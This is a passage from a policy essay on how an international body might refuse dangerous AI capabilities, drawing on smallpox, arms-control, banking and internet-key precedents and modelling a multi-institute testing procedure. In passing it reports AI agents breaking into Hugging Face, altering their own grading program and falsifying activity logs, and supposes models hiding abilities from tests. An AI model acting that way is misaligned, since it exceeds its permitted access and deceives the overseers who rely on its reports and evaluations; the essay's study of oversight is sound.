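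The World Health Organization (WHO) persuaded laboratories to destroy their smallpox samples or hand them over, and by 1984 only two declared stocks remained, in the United States and the Soviet Union. The American stock is in Atlanta, and the Russian stock has been at the Vector institute in Siberia since 1994. Scientists who want to work with the live virus must submit a proposal to a WHO advisory committee and get the WHO's approval. WHO teams inspect both laboratories about every two years. Under WHO rules, no other laboratory may hold more than a fifth of the virus's genetic code.

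The Assembly has had much less success getting rid of the virus. WHO experts first proposed destroying the stocks by the end of 1993. In 1996 the Assembly set a date of June 1999. In 1999 it allowed the United States and Russia to keep the virus until 2002 at the latest, and in 2002 it extended the permission without a new date. It has gone back to the question several times since. Many countries without the virus wanted it destroyed, while the United States and Russia wanted more research on drugs and vaccines. The research led to the antiviral drug tecovirimat, which American regulators approved in 2018 after experiments that included the live virus.

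An international body can therefore control what people do with a dangerous capability, even without binding law, if those who hold the capability cooperate. The Assembly's resolutions on the stocks are only recommendations, but both countries submit their research for approval. The Assembly hasn't been able to make either country give up the virus.

A withheld AI model is similar in some ways. Its parameters may be stored on one company's servers, much as the virus is kept in a freezer, and an outside committee could approve each use. However, a thief can copy the parameters in hours, and a published model cannot be confined to one place.

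The arrangement also relied on the two official custodians of smallpox being honest, and one was not. Ken Alibek, a senior official in the Soviet weapons programme who moved to the United States in 1992, said that the Soviet Union had secretly produced smallpox as a weapon while it was a custodian.

That programme also violated the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons and has nearly 190 member states. In 1979, four years after the convention took effect, anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and the convention had no inspectors to check, as it still doesn't today. Negotiators spent years on an inspection system, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would fail to catch cheats and would expose the secrets of American companies and defence laboratories. AI builders would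 probably object to inspections on the same grounds.

The convention has a stronger legal basis than the smallpox arrangement, but people outside a laboratory have less reason to trust that it works. By Buchanan and Keohane's standard, that weakens its claim to legitimacy, since nobody can tell how much benefit it provides. The Chemical Weapons Convention shows that governments will sometimes accept better checks. Belfield cites the rigorous inspections carried out by the organisation that enforces it as a precedent for AI.

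### Rules for banks and rules for hackers

Bank regulators have built a fairly effective international system that has no power to give orders. The Basel Committee, made up of central banks and supervisors from 28 jurisdictions, agrees on minimum standards. After the 2008 financial crisis, it decided that a bank should have at least $4.50 of its owners' money for every $100 of assets, weighted by risk. The committee's charter gives its decisions no legal force, so each member has to write them into its own law. Members then review one another's rules. In 2014 they judged the EU's "materially non-compliant", but the EU faced no penalty.

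The G20 group of large economies set up the Financial Stability Board in 2009 to watch for dangers to the whole financial system. The board's charter creates no legal obligations, but every year the board publishes a list of about 30 banks whose failure would do damage around the world, and national regulators make those banks hold more capital. AI regulators could copy this arrangement quite easily. A committee could list the models that can attack well-defended computer systems, and each country would then require extra safeguards from their developers under its own law.

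Countries follow the Basel banking rules largely because investors and foreign regulators distrust banks that don't. French President Emmanuel Macron wants similar pressure on AI companies. He told a summit in Barbados in November that agreeing to a set of security principles should be a condition of market access, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*.

The small membership makes agreement easier but gives outsiders little say. Kenya takes part in a regional group that the Financial Stability Board consults, but it is a member of neither body. These regulators also have authority over banks but not AI builders. They can make a bank in Madrid install security updates faster, but they can't stop a company from releasing the model that finds the bank's weaknesses.

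Cyber diplomats deal with a danger much closer to Mythos, but their rules mostly concern how states use their hacking skills. One of the 11 voluntary norms that a UN expert group agreed in 2015 is that a state shouldn't knowingly damage another country's critical infrastructure in peacetime. A state could build the world's best hacking model without breaking any of the norms, as long as it never attacked infrastructure such as hospitals. Under another norm, states should try to prevent the spread of malicious tools, but it is hard to call a model malicious when it finds flaws for the people who repair them.

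Governments have good reasons for regulating what people do with hacking tools rather than the tools themselves. Security teams test networks with the same exploits that criminals use to steal from them. Intelligence agencies also keep such tools and don't want to give them up, and no inspector could count copies of a program. The UN's cybercrime convention, which opened for signature in October 2025, covers tools only if they were designed or adapted primarily for crime and the person supplying them intends a crime, so a general-purpose model would usually fall outside it.

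In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 countries that coordinate their export controls, added software for breaking into computers to its control list. Security researchers complained that the wording would stop them from sharing information about flaws with colleagues abroad, and in 2017 the members exempted such exchanges. An international refusal of cyber capabilities would need similar exceptions from the start, or it would hinder defenders before it hindered attackers.

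### Where talks on AI stood in December 2026

At the start of December 2026, no international body had the authority to refuse an AI capability. The UN had set up a group of scientists and a forum for discussion, and a growing number of governments were asking for more.

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members, from 37 countries. They serve as individuals, and the UN doesn't review or approve their findings. Their reports cover only non-military AI and must be relevant to policy without prescribing it. In a preliminary report in July 2026, the panel found that the institutions needed for independent assessments of AI risk "remain embryonic", according to The Indian Express' *Why the UN’s first scientific report on AI wants governments to act*. It also found that the United States had 75% of the computing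 power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters and China had 15%.

In September the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), a brief on the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. Its main finding was that a bad AI goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had come together outside a laboratory. The panel did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is, but it suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security. The UN Charter gives the Security Council responsibility for international security, so governments could cite the brief to argue that the Council should act.

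According to the panel's web page on the brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to spot every pattern. This is the best evidence that a global body would offer something companies and governments can't provide separately. But the panel had to rely on disclosures from OpenAI and Hugging Face, an investigation by the research group METR, and other published work. It has no power to demand evidence, and it offered options instead of recommendations.

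The UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance opened in Geneva on 6 July. Guterres said that 111 of the countries attending had never taken part in a discussion of AI. The next meeting is due in New York in May 2027, according to Legit.ng's *As AI agents evolve, UN panel calls for stronger safety measures*. An annual meeting helps governments learn about AI, but the US order against Fable 5 began and ended before the Geneva meeting opened.

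On 21 September the leaders of Norway and Finland published a more ambitious proposal. President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) asks UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". The 22 original signatories included the leaders of Kenya, Germany, Canada and Singapore. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the United States, China, Britain and France were not among them, and that the text sets no thresholds. By November, 32 states had signed, according to the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill. Even if governments built exactly what the text describes, the response to a dangerous model would be to convene states, and their ability to stop it would depend on powers that nobody has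 yet drafted.

Guterres and Mottley followed this with a one-day summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November. Business Standard reports that Guterres asked countries to develop, within a year, a framework for managing AI risks, with common approaches to testing and independent oversight of advanced models. Gill described the framework as neither a treaty nor a regulation, according to Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*. Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* calls the closing declaration a political appeal by the hosts and reports finding no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing. Others will have to finish the work because Guterres leaves office at the end of December.

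Mottley also asked that Barbados be able to switch off a foreign model in an emergency, as a condition of buying it. This would be much easier to arrange than a treaty, since a government can put the condition into its next contract. But it would protect Barbados only from models that its own ministries use.

### Washington and Beijing

The United States and China, the two governments whose agreement matters most, have been holding their own talks. After a summit in Washington in September, they announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. They didn't agree on a name for the dialogue. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House announcing a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, in line with Trump's dislike of the term "artificial intelligence", and the Chinese government confirming an "AI Dialogue".

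The planned US-China incident channel could do some good. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, expects it to be used if, for example, an AI agent breaks into computer systems in the other country. But he told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first need rules requiring their own companies to report such incidents. Those rules would matter in practice, since OpenAI learned of a break-in in August and didn't tell Australia until September. A hotline also only helps after an incident has begun, and neither government has agreed to withhold any AI capability.

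Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said beforehand he wanted the two countries to share good practice in testing advanced models. Afterwards he said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. The same article quotes Trump as opposing "any form of globalist regulation", so an international veto over American models is very unlikely while he is president.

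China has been friendlier to the UN, at least in public. It has proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 2025) argues for a global system centred on the UN and criticises export controls as zero-sum thinking. The report was written for the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, with contributors from several large Chinese companies. China would gain from a system that loosened American control over chips, so we can't tell from its support for a UN system whether it would let foreigners inspect a Chinese laboratory.

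### An agency, a limit and a joint project

Three proposals would give an international body real influence over which capabilities exist. They differ most in who would decide and what would happen to a country that ignored the decision. The agency's voting rules in the table are those of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites.

| Proposal | Who votes | What triggers a refusal | How it is enforced | How it ends |
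|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI agency, backed by a chip agreement (Belfield) | At the IAEA, a board of 35 states, usually by majority | A country fails to regulate its builders to the agreed standard | The country can't import advanced AI chips | The agency certifies the country's rules |
| Limit on frontier AI (Finke) | The signatories, assumed to be NATO members and China | A training run would use more computing power than the limit allows | Damage to reputation, perhaps sanctions | The limit rises when agreed conditions are met; a state can also withdraw |
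| Joint development project (Belfield) | The United States and its allies, under rules they would have to negotiate | The partners decide not to train or deploy a model | The partners control the computers | The partners change their minds |

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared the institution he wants to the IAEA, as Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reports. But the IAEA can't forbid or close a reactor. It checks whether nuclear material is where a state says it is, and if it finds a violation, it can report the state to the Security Council. Its board reported Iran in February 2006, by 27 votes to three with five abstentions, and the Council imposed sanctions that December. If an AI agency with the same design reported the United States or China over an AI model, that country could veto any sanctions.

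The Non-Proliferation Treaty also lets the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France keep their nuclear weapons, and these five countries accept inspections only at sites they volunteer. An AI treaty with the same exception would require thorough inspections of a laboratory in Brazil but not of most laboratories in California. Other countries accepted the nuclear terms in the 1960s partly because the treaty promised them help with peaceful nuclear power and eventual disarmament by the five. They would want something comparable for AI, such as guaranteed access to defensive models.

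Belfield would rely on access to chips instead of the Security Council. Countries whose rules the agency hadn't certified couldn't import the most advanced chips. He argues that this could work better than nuclear controls because fewer companies are involved. Each of the nuclear-related goods under international export controls has between six and 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. The threat would be powerful against most countries but weak against the United States, which designs the best chips and would have to agree to cut off its own AI developers. It would also get weaker against China as Chinese chips improved. Belfield admits that his proposals would be much less useful if better algorithms let developers get the same results with much less computing.

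An agreement to limit frontier AI would deal with the United States and China directly. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines how such an agreement should end, which most proposals neglect. Finke reviewed major arms control and environmental treaties, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Paris Agreement, and found that none specifies the conditions for ending the whole treaty because it has served its purpose. They mostly set out how a dissatisfied state can leave.

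This gap matters more for AI, because a permanent limit would block medicines and other benefits along with the danger. Finke considers several ways to end or relax such a limit. A fixed expiry date is easy to verify, but companies could stockpile chips while they wait and then race. The signatories could let a council of experts decide when the danger had fallen far enough, but governments may not want to hand over a judgement that covers both unemployment and human extinction. As a compromise, he recommends a fixed initial period during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing the limit.

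A state could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances after four months' notice. Finke bases this period on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, which took around four months. A signatory that saw an outsider start building would therefore be free to respond by the time the outsider finished. This reassures governments that joining won't leave them helpless, but it also means the limit would hold only as long as each major power wanted it to.

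Finke acknowledges that a cap on computing power would slow progress without stopping it, since data and algorithms would keep improving. A model trained just below the limit in 2028 might therefore be more dangerous than one trained above it in 2026. He also assumes weak enforcement, in which a violator mainly loses reputation. Others have suggested giving the signatories shared technical control over each other's AI hardware, which would make cheating much harder.

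Belfield's joint project avoids the enforcement problem because the same governments would own the computers and decide what to train on them. If the partners voted against a capability, their engineers wouldn't build it. He expects the project to start with a small pilot, absorb the remaining private efforts over time, and eventually make agreements with adversaries.

Under this plan, the governments would build the model themselves. Having paid for it, they would want to use it, and they would be judging their own work, much as Anthropic does now. The project would also be very expensive to start. Anthropic alone has about $900 billion in computing commitments, so governments would have to spend on that scale or take over companies that don't want to sell. Kenya would also have no vote unless the United States invited it.

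By Buchanan and Keohane's standard, the agency has the best claim of the three to speak for the world if it opens its board to all regions and its findings to outside experts. The limit could reduce the danger more because it binds the countries that matter, but 33 states would set a rule whose burdens and benefits fall on everyone. Those states could strengthen their claim by letting other countries join on equal terms and publishing the evidence for each decision to keep or relax the limit. The joint project has the weakest claim, although it might be the best at keeping to its decisions.

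### Governments that nobody elected

A sceptic can object that governments, even together, don't represent humanity. The September call carries the names of the president of Kazakhstan and the foreign ministers of Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates, none of whom got his job in a free election. The V-Dem Institute, a Swedish research centre that measures democracy, counted 91 autocracies and 88 democracies in 2024, and estimated that 72% of the world's people lived in the autocracies. A majority in the General Assembly could therefore consist of governments that most of their citizens never chose.

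Buchanan and Keohane have a partial answer, because for them only the consent of democratic states counts towards legitimacy. An autocracy can be a member without adding to the institution's moral authority, but its membership can still be necessary. China has to agree to any serious limit on AI because it has jurisdiction over Chinese AI developers, just as the Soviet Union had to agree to arms control because it had missiles. Negotiators can accept a government's agreement because of what it controls, without claiming that it represents its people.

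Counting only democratic consent leaves out people who live under undemocratic governments. A nurse in Chengdu would add nothing to the institution's legitimacy, although an attack on her hospital would be as bad as one on a hospital in Lisbon. Nobody has a good solution to this. The institution could at least publish its evidence in her language and hear from doctors and engineers who don't work for her government, as the UN's scientific panel does through members who serve in their personal capacity.

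Elected governments also represent people loosely. Kenya's President William Ruto signed the call for control of AI, but Kenyans had elected him four years earlier for other reasons. A nurse in Nairobi is represented at the UN through a president, a foreign minister and an ambassador, and her opinion may not be reflected in Kenya's vote. Still, she can vote against Ruto, while she has no vote on who runs Anthropic or the US Commerce Department. An international refusal would have an imperfect mandate, but that doesn't mean a company or a foreign government would have a better one.

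The stronger worry is that unelected governments might misuse the power. A regime that fears its own citizens might try to block a model because it helps them get around censorship, and claim that the model endangers security. States could guard against that by limiting the institution to a short list of harms, such as mass-casualty weapons and attacks on critical infrastructure, and by requiring evidence for each refusal. A government that wanted to ban a translation tool used by dissidents would then have to provide evidence that the tool could contribute to one of those harms.

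## Approval or refusal by independent witnesses in many countries

One possible design would give a panel of international witnesses the power to approve or refuse an AI capability. Nobody could release the capability, or stop its release, until enough of the witnesses had examined the evidence and signed. No AI capability has ever gone before such a panel, but the main parts of the procedure already work in other fields.

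The argument for this design is that a decision can earn trust, even though nobody represents humanity, if people who distrust one another have all checked it. In a Kenyan election, for example, agents of the rival candidates watch the count at each polling station and sign the result form. None of them speaks for the whole country, and each wants a particular candidate to win. A voter can rely on the form because a false number would have given at least one agent a reason to object.

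Suppose an American institute announces that a Chinese model can shut down power stations. People in Nairobi may suspect the institute of protecting American companies. If a Chinese institute signs the same finding, that suspicion is much harder to maintain. The two signatures would be weaker evidence if both governments wanted to suppress the model, for example because it helped people avoid surveillance. So the witnesses need opposing interests in the particular question, and even rival countries may not have them.

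The argument also works best for questions of fact. Nine laboratories can establish whether a model breaks into a well-defended server, but they have no special insight into how much risk people should accept.

### Keys, sensors and signatures

The internet already relies on a small group of international witnesses. When someone types her bank's web address, her computer looks up the matching numerical address, and digital signatures can show that nobody has tampered with the answer. Those signatures all depend on one master key, called the root key. ICANN, the American non-profit that coordinates internet names, keeps it offline in guarded buildings in California and Virginia, and staff use it only at a formal ceremony.

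IANA, the arm of ICANN that runs the ceremonies, invites outsiders to take part. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists 21 of them from 17 countries, including China and the United States. Fourteen help unlock the key, seven at each building, and the other seven hold shares of a backup. Representatives may not be directly affiliated with ICANN or Verisign, the company that maintains the internet's top-level directory.

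Unlocking the key takes three of seven smart cards. According to IANA's *Key Ceremony Roles*, staff try to have at least four of the outside officers present in case one can't finish. The cards stay in safe deposit boxes, and under IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2024), opening a box requires both a staff member's key and the officer's. An outside auditor attends, and members of the public can too. A typical ceremony covers three months, according to IANA's *Key Signing Ceremonies*, so the permission runs out unless the officers return.

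APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025), written by one of the outsiders, explains that their presence helps maintain public trust. They can vouch that staff followed the script, but they don't judge whether the directory is correct. They would also struggle to block a ceremony, because five of the seven officers would have to refuse. In April 2020, when the pandemic prevented travel, officers sent in their keys and watched remotely while staff produced nine months' worth of signatures at once. An AI procedure would need a similar plan for emergencies.

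The monitoring network for the nuclear test ban lets its members check whether a claim is true. Its instruments record shock waves in the ground, the oceans and the air, and collect radioactive particles and gases. The *Annual Report 2025* (2026) of the CTBTO, the organisation preparing for the treaty's entry into force, reports 293 certified stations out of a planned 321. The complete network will have sites in 89 countries.

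All 187 signatories can receive the same data, much of it in real time. The treaty gives every party an equal right of verification, whatever its wealth or technical ability, and forbids the organisation's staff to take instructions from any government (CTBTO, 2023). The organisation also supplies software and trains analysts so that countries without their own experts can interpret the data. The member states make the final judgement about whether an event was a nuclear test.

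The network detected all six North Korean nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017 but couldn't prevent them. CTBTO's *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2025) explains that inspectors can't visit a suspected site until the treaty is in force. That requires ratification by 44 named countries, and nine are missing, including the United States, China and Russia.

Witnesses to an AI capability would also need someone to give them access to it, because a model on a company's servers gives off no signal that they could detect from abroad. An underground explosion, by contrast, shakes the ground in other countries whether or not the country that caused it cooperates.

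*Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (Syta, Tamas and colleagues, 2015) describes a way to make software updates, website certificates and similar official statements valid only if witnesses have signed them. The issuing authority publishes a list of witnesses and sends them each new statement. A user's computer rejects the statement unless enough of them have signed. A thief who has stolen the authority's key must then also steal many witnesses' keys or show the witnesses the forgery. The prototype collected signatures from about 8,000 witnesses in roughly two seconds, so collecting nine would be easy.

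A witness's signature means only that the witness saw the statement and didn't immediately find anything wrong with it. That still helps against secrecy, because if data centres refused to run unsigned models, a builder couldn't quietly supply a dangerous one to a favoured customer. But in this design the authority chooses its own witnesses, and a company whose model is under examination shouldn't be allowed to do that.

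### One release, step by step

Suppose a Californian company wants to release a model, and nine testing institutes, each in a different country, act as witnesses on whether it can break into well-defended networks without human help. The procedure might run as follows, though the numbers are only illustrative.

1. Months earlier, the participating countries agree on a definition. For example, a model has the capability if it takes over at least two of ten actively defended test networks.
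2. On day 1, the company seals its evidence. It publishes cryptographic hashes of the model's parameters, its own test results and its logs, so that nobody can later swap the model or edit the results unnoticed.
3. Over the next two weeks, each institute tests the model through a monitored connection, using the agreed test and at least one of its own. The institutes don't compare results until all of them have recorded their findings, so a hesitant one can't copy a confident one.
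4. On day 14, each institute signs a finding that it flags the model, doesn't flag it, or couldn't finish. If the company blocked the tests, that counts as a flag, because otherwise it could pass by refusing to cooperate. If the institute was merely slow, it doesn't count, or a government could stop a release by doing nothing.
5. If at least three institutes flag the model, a 30-day hold begins. With fewer flags, the company may go ahead, subject to national law.
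6. Within two days, the institutes publish who signed what, and why. They keep the details of any software flaws private until the makers have fixed them.
7. The hold lapses on day 44 unless three institutes sign again, with reasons that take account of any new safeguards.
8. The company can appeal to a panel that took no part in the tests. So can a country that wants the model for its own defence, or one that fears it. The panel answers within ten days.

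Medical researchers also take the precaution of agreeing on the definition first. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), a paper on who controls frontier AI, points out that researchers who don't write down in advance what counts as a pass can change the standard to fit the result.

Two weeks is too slow for a model that is already in use, so the rules could let three institutes order a three-day stop within hours. Such a stop would have suited the June 2026 dispute over Fable 5 fairly well, because nine laboratories could have tested within days how serious the bypass was.

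Testing by a rival country's institute would be the hardest step to arrange. The US government would fear that Chinese testers might copy an American model's abilities, and the Chinese government would have the same fear about American testers. Limiting testers to a set number of questions over a monitored connection reduces that risk, but they may miss something if they can't retrain the model or examine its parameters. Governments would have to decide how much accuracy to give up for secrecy.

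### How many flags should stop a release

Suppose each of the nine institutes flags a dangerous model 70% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. These rates are invented, since nobody has measured the real ones. The chance that exactly *k* institutes flag a model is C(9, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(9 − *k*), where C(9, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* institutes from nine and *p* is 0.7 for a dangerous model or 0.1 for a safe one.

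One institute deciding alone would hold 10% of safe releases and catch 70% of dangerous ones. If a single flag from any of the nine institutes is enough for a hold, they hold 61% of safe releases, because the chance that none of them raises a false alarm is 0.9^9, or 39%. Builders would soon want to leave if so many safe releases were held. If a hold takes three flags, the institutes hold 5% of safe releases and catch 99.6% of dangerous ones, which is better than one institute on both counts. If it takes five, they hold 0.1% of safe releases but catch 90% of dangerous ones.

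Even a 5% error rate leads to many mistaken holds if dangerous models are rare. If ten of 1,000 releases were dangerous, a three-flag rule would hold nearly all ten, along with about 52 of the 990 safe models, so roughly five holds in six would be mistakes. A four-flag rule would hold only about eight safe models, but would miss about two more dangerous ones in every 10,000 releases. On these figures, three flags is the better choice only if one dangerous release does more harm than about 210 unnecessary holds. That is plausible if a hold lasts 30 days and the model could shut down hospitals, but much less plausible if a hold can last for years.

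The calculation also assumes that the institutes' mistakes are independent, which may not be true. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that in July 2026 OpenAI's agents altered the program that graded them and falsified their own activity logs. If all nine institutes relied on logs like those, they would all make the same mistake.

Suppose that one dangerous model in five hides its ability from every available test, and that each institute flags 87.5% of the rest. Each institute's overall rate is still 70%, but together they now catch only 80% of dangerous models. Lowering the threshold to a single flag or adding more institutes that use the same tests wouldn't help, because none of them would flag the hidden models. The procedure would gain more from having one institute study the model's internal workings while the others test its behaviour.

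Politics can do as much damage. Three institutes might answer to governments that want to stop every release by a foreign rival, or to governments that want every release to go ahead. The table shows what happens if the other six remain honest and independent. The rule in the last row divides the nine institutes into three political groups of three and requires flags from at least two institutes in each of at least two groups.

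| Flags needed for a hold | Safe models held | Dangerous models held | Safe models held if one group always flags | Dangerous models held if one group never flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 61% | Over 99.9% | 100% | 99.9% |
| Three | 5% | 99.6% | 100% | 93% |
| Four | 0.8% | 97% | 47% | 74% |
| Five | 0.1% | 90% | 11% | 42% |
| Two in each of two groups | 0.2% | 88% | 6% | 61% |

A hostile group can stop everything under the three-flag rule, while a permissive group lets more than half of the dangerous models through under the five-flag rule. Grouping the institutes performs slightly worse than the five-flag rule when everyone is honest, but better when one group is dishonest. Grouping would still fail if two groups made a deal, and governments would argue about which group a country like India belongs to.

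Colluding witnesses might also sign one version of the record and show other people a different one. Syta and colleagues cite a standard result in computing that it takes 3*f* + 1 participants to stop *f* colluders from doing this. Nine witnesses could therefore guard against two colluders, but guarding against three would take ten.

### What companies and institutes do now

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with much the same access as employees. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work directly. Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group. Other evaluators published an open letter arguing that nobody who does significant other business with a laboratory should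 be its embedded evaluator.

The companies also negotiated over what evaluators could say in public. Amodei had promised that evaluators could publish key findings without editorial control, but Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites unnamed sources who said both companies were seeking strict control as late as 5 October. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had previously worked with decided for themselves what to publish. It reserved the right to approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information.

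On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Six people from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask them to remove confidential information, but it can't ask them to remove a finding because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi approves of the choice of evaluators but thinks the access falls short of what Altman promised.

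Unlike a foreign institute on a monitored connection, these evaluators can see training data and early versions of a model, so they are more likely to notice an ability that the standard tests miss. They are less convincing as witnesses for the rest of the world, because the company under examination chose them and they can warn but not stop anything.

National testing institutes are more independent of the builders. In November 2024, nine countries and the European Union formed an international network of these institutes. The founding members included Kenya and Singapore but not China. Members have run joint tests, mainly to compare their methods. The British and American institutes also tested OpenAI's o1 model together before its release in December 2024, and their findings served as advice to the company. The institutes also need the builder's cooperation to test closed models.

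Drawing on her work as an AI auditor, August (2026) similarly complains in *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI* that outsiders generally learn about a system's failures only through the goodwill of the people who built it. She wants laws that require companies to register frontier models before deployment, report incidents by a fixed deadline and accept independent audits of their test environments. In countries that adopted such laws, witnesses could then demand access instead of asking for it.

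Rosenbacke and colleagues go further and would give outsiders the authority to stop certain actions. A team of supervisors would work inside each laboratory, paid from a common fund supported by all the participating laboratories, so that none paid its own supervisors. A concern would go to a senior manager, then to the board, then to an independent body, with a time limit at each stage. The team could halt any action on a short, published list, such as releasing a model above a stated capability level or letting agents operate outside a closed test environment.

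A resident team could act much faster than nine institutes abroad. But it is a single team, whose members may share blind spots, and Rosenbacke and colleagues themselves cite the legal maxim that one witness is no witness. The two designs might work best together, with the resident team starting a stop of a few days and the international witnesses deciding whether to extend it.

The paper leaves the decision to extend a stop to the proposed independent body, which isn't quite suited to making it. The body would have five to seven members, and no contributor could supply more than 20% of its money. But its suggested terms limit it to publicly judging what companies say about who can stop them. It wouldn't evaluate models, so it would need technical findings from others before it could sensibly extend a stop.

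### Who appoints the witnesses, and who has to obey them

Signatures from nine witnesses can show that a model is dangerous, but they don't give anyone the right to stop it. Kenya's Supreme Court annulled the 2017 presidential election partly because of irregular result forms. Its power to do so came from the constitution, not from the agents who had signed the forms.

Engineers could try to avoid this problem by building the rule into hardware. If chips could not run a large model without approval from seven institutes, the rule would be hard to disobey. In *Is Decentralized AI Governable?*, Hu and Rong (2026) favour governing through technical design where AI runs on networks with no operator who could be given orders. They warn that such a system becomes unaccountable technocratic power unless it meets the conditions of legitimacy, contestability, transparency and non-domination (roughly,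 that nobody is subject to another's arbitrary will). The chip rule would give the heads of nine institutes power over every company and user in the world. Published reasons and appeals would help with transparency and contestability, but somebody with authority would still have to approve the rule itself.

The test-ban treaty offers a reasonable way to choose the witnesses. Its executive council will start work once the treaty enters into force, with 51 seats divided among six regions, including ten for Africa and eight for South-East Asia, the Pacific and the Far East. Within each region, at least a third of the seats go to countries chosen for nuclear capabilities relevant to the treaty, or for criteria such as monitoring expertise. One seat rotates alphabetically, and the region fills the others by rotation or election. A panel of witnesses for AI could likewise reserve some places for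 the most skilled institutes and rotate the rest.

Few countries have an institute that can test a frontier model, so institutes in the rotating places would need training and equipment first. They would also need protection from their own governments. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that members of their independent body serve fixed three-year terms and be removed only by a majority of the other members. An AI panel could adopt the same rule, but a government that disliked a finding could still cut its institute's budget unless the money came from a common fund.

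A contract could make builders obey for a while. But Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge that a contract binds only those who sign it, and that a company facing a costly stop could withdraw or move the work to another country. They suggest that the power to stop a release should take effect only once a set number of laboratories have signed, so that the first to sign doesn't fall behind those that haven't. Insurers and cloud companies could also make supervision a condition of doing business with them.

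Only the home state can reliably compel a builder. The US Congress could pass a law that automatically suspends a release when enough witnesses sign a finding against it, but this would give foreign institutes a share in a decision about an American company, and President Trump opposes such arrangements. A weaker law, which might have a better chance of passing, could require the Secretary of Commerce to respond to a signed finding within a week, either by stopping the release or by publishing his reasons for allowing it. The decision would then remain with an official whom American voters can indirectly remove.

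Other governments could act on a finding within their own territory without waiting for the US government. The European Commission would find it easier to justify asking a provider for safeguards if institutes with opposed interests had signed the finding. Kenya could refuse to buy a flagged model for its hospitals. A treaty body could adopt the procedure if its members gave it the authority.

None of this would work for an open-weight model that is already public, as Kimi K3 was when the British and American institutes assessed it. Witnesses would have to examine such a model before the builder published its parameters, so the builder's home state would have to require the builder to delay publication.

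## Whether refusing needs the same mandate as permitting

If any three of nine testing institutes can put a release on hold, they can block it even when the other six want to allow it. Some people think this is right because imposing a risk on everyone requires consent, while declining to impose it doesn't. On this view, a company or government needs less authority to refuse a capability than to permit it.

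Critics reply that withholding a useful capability also affects other people. Suppose an attacker gets into a hospital's network through a security flaw that a withheld model would have found. The hospital had no more say in the decision to withhold the model than it would have had in a decision to release it. On this view, whoever refuses a useful capability needs the same mandate as whoever permits it.

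The argument for the asymmetry has three premises:

- Nobody should have to bear a serious risk that someone else creates without agreeing to it, in person or through a representative. Leaving things as they are needs no such agreement.
- The harm from a release may be permanent, whereas whoever refuses can change their mind later.
- One builder can expose everybody by releasing a capability, but one builder can't protect everybody by refusing.

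The premise about consent depends on what happens if nobody acts. A landowner who wants to burn brushwood on a dry hillside needs the agreement of the village below, but she seems to need nobody's agreement to leave it alone. Where wildfires are common, though, the brushwood is also a danger, and a small planned fire can save the village from a much bigger one. Software flaws are like the brushwood because they exist whether or not anyone releases a model that finds them. The premise works better for a capability to design new viruses, since most people face no threat that only this capability could remove.

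The argument that refusing needs a weaker mandate than permitting suits companies better than governments. A company that withholds its own model merely fails to help, but a government that forbids a willing company to supply a willing hospital prevents someone else from helping. That requires a much better reason, just as a bystander needs a much better reason to hold back someone with a rope than to not throw one to a drowning man himself.

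### One mistaken release is enough

The unilateralist's curse is a mathematical form of the idea that one builder can decide for everybody. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes several people who can each take an action that affects everyone. All of them want what is best for everyone, and each acts on her own estimate of the result. If the action is harmful, the chance that at least one of them overestimates its value and goes ahead rises with the number of people. One of the paper's examples is Thomas Austin, who brought European rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many people could have done this, and only one of them had to think a few rabbits would do little harm.

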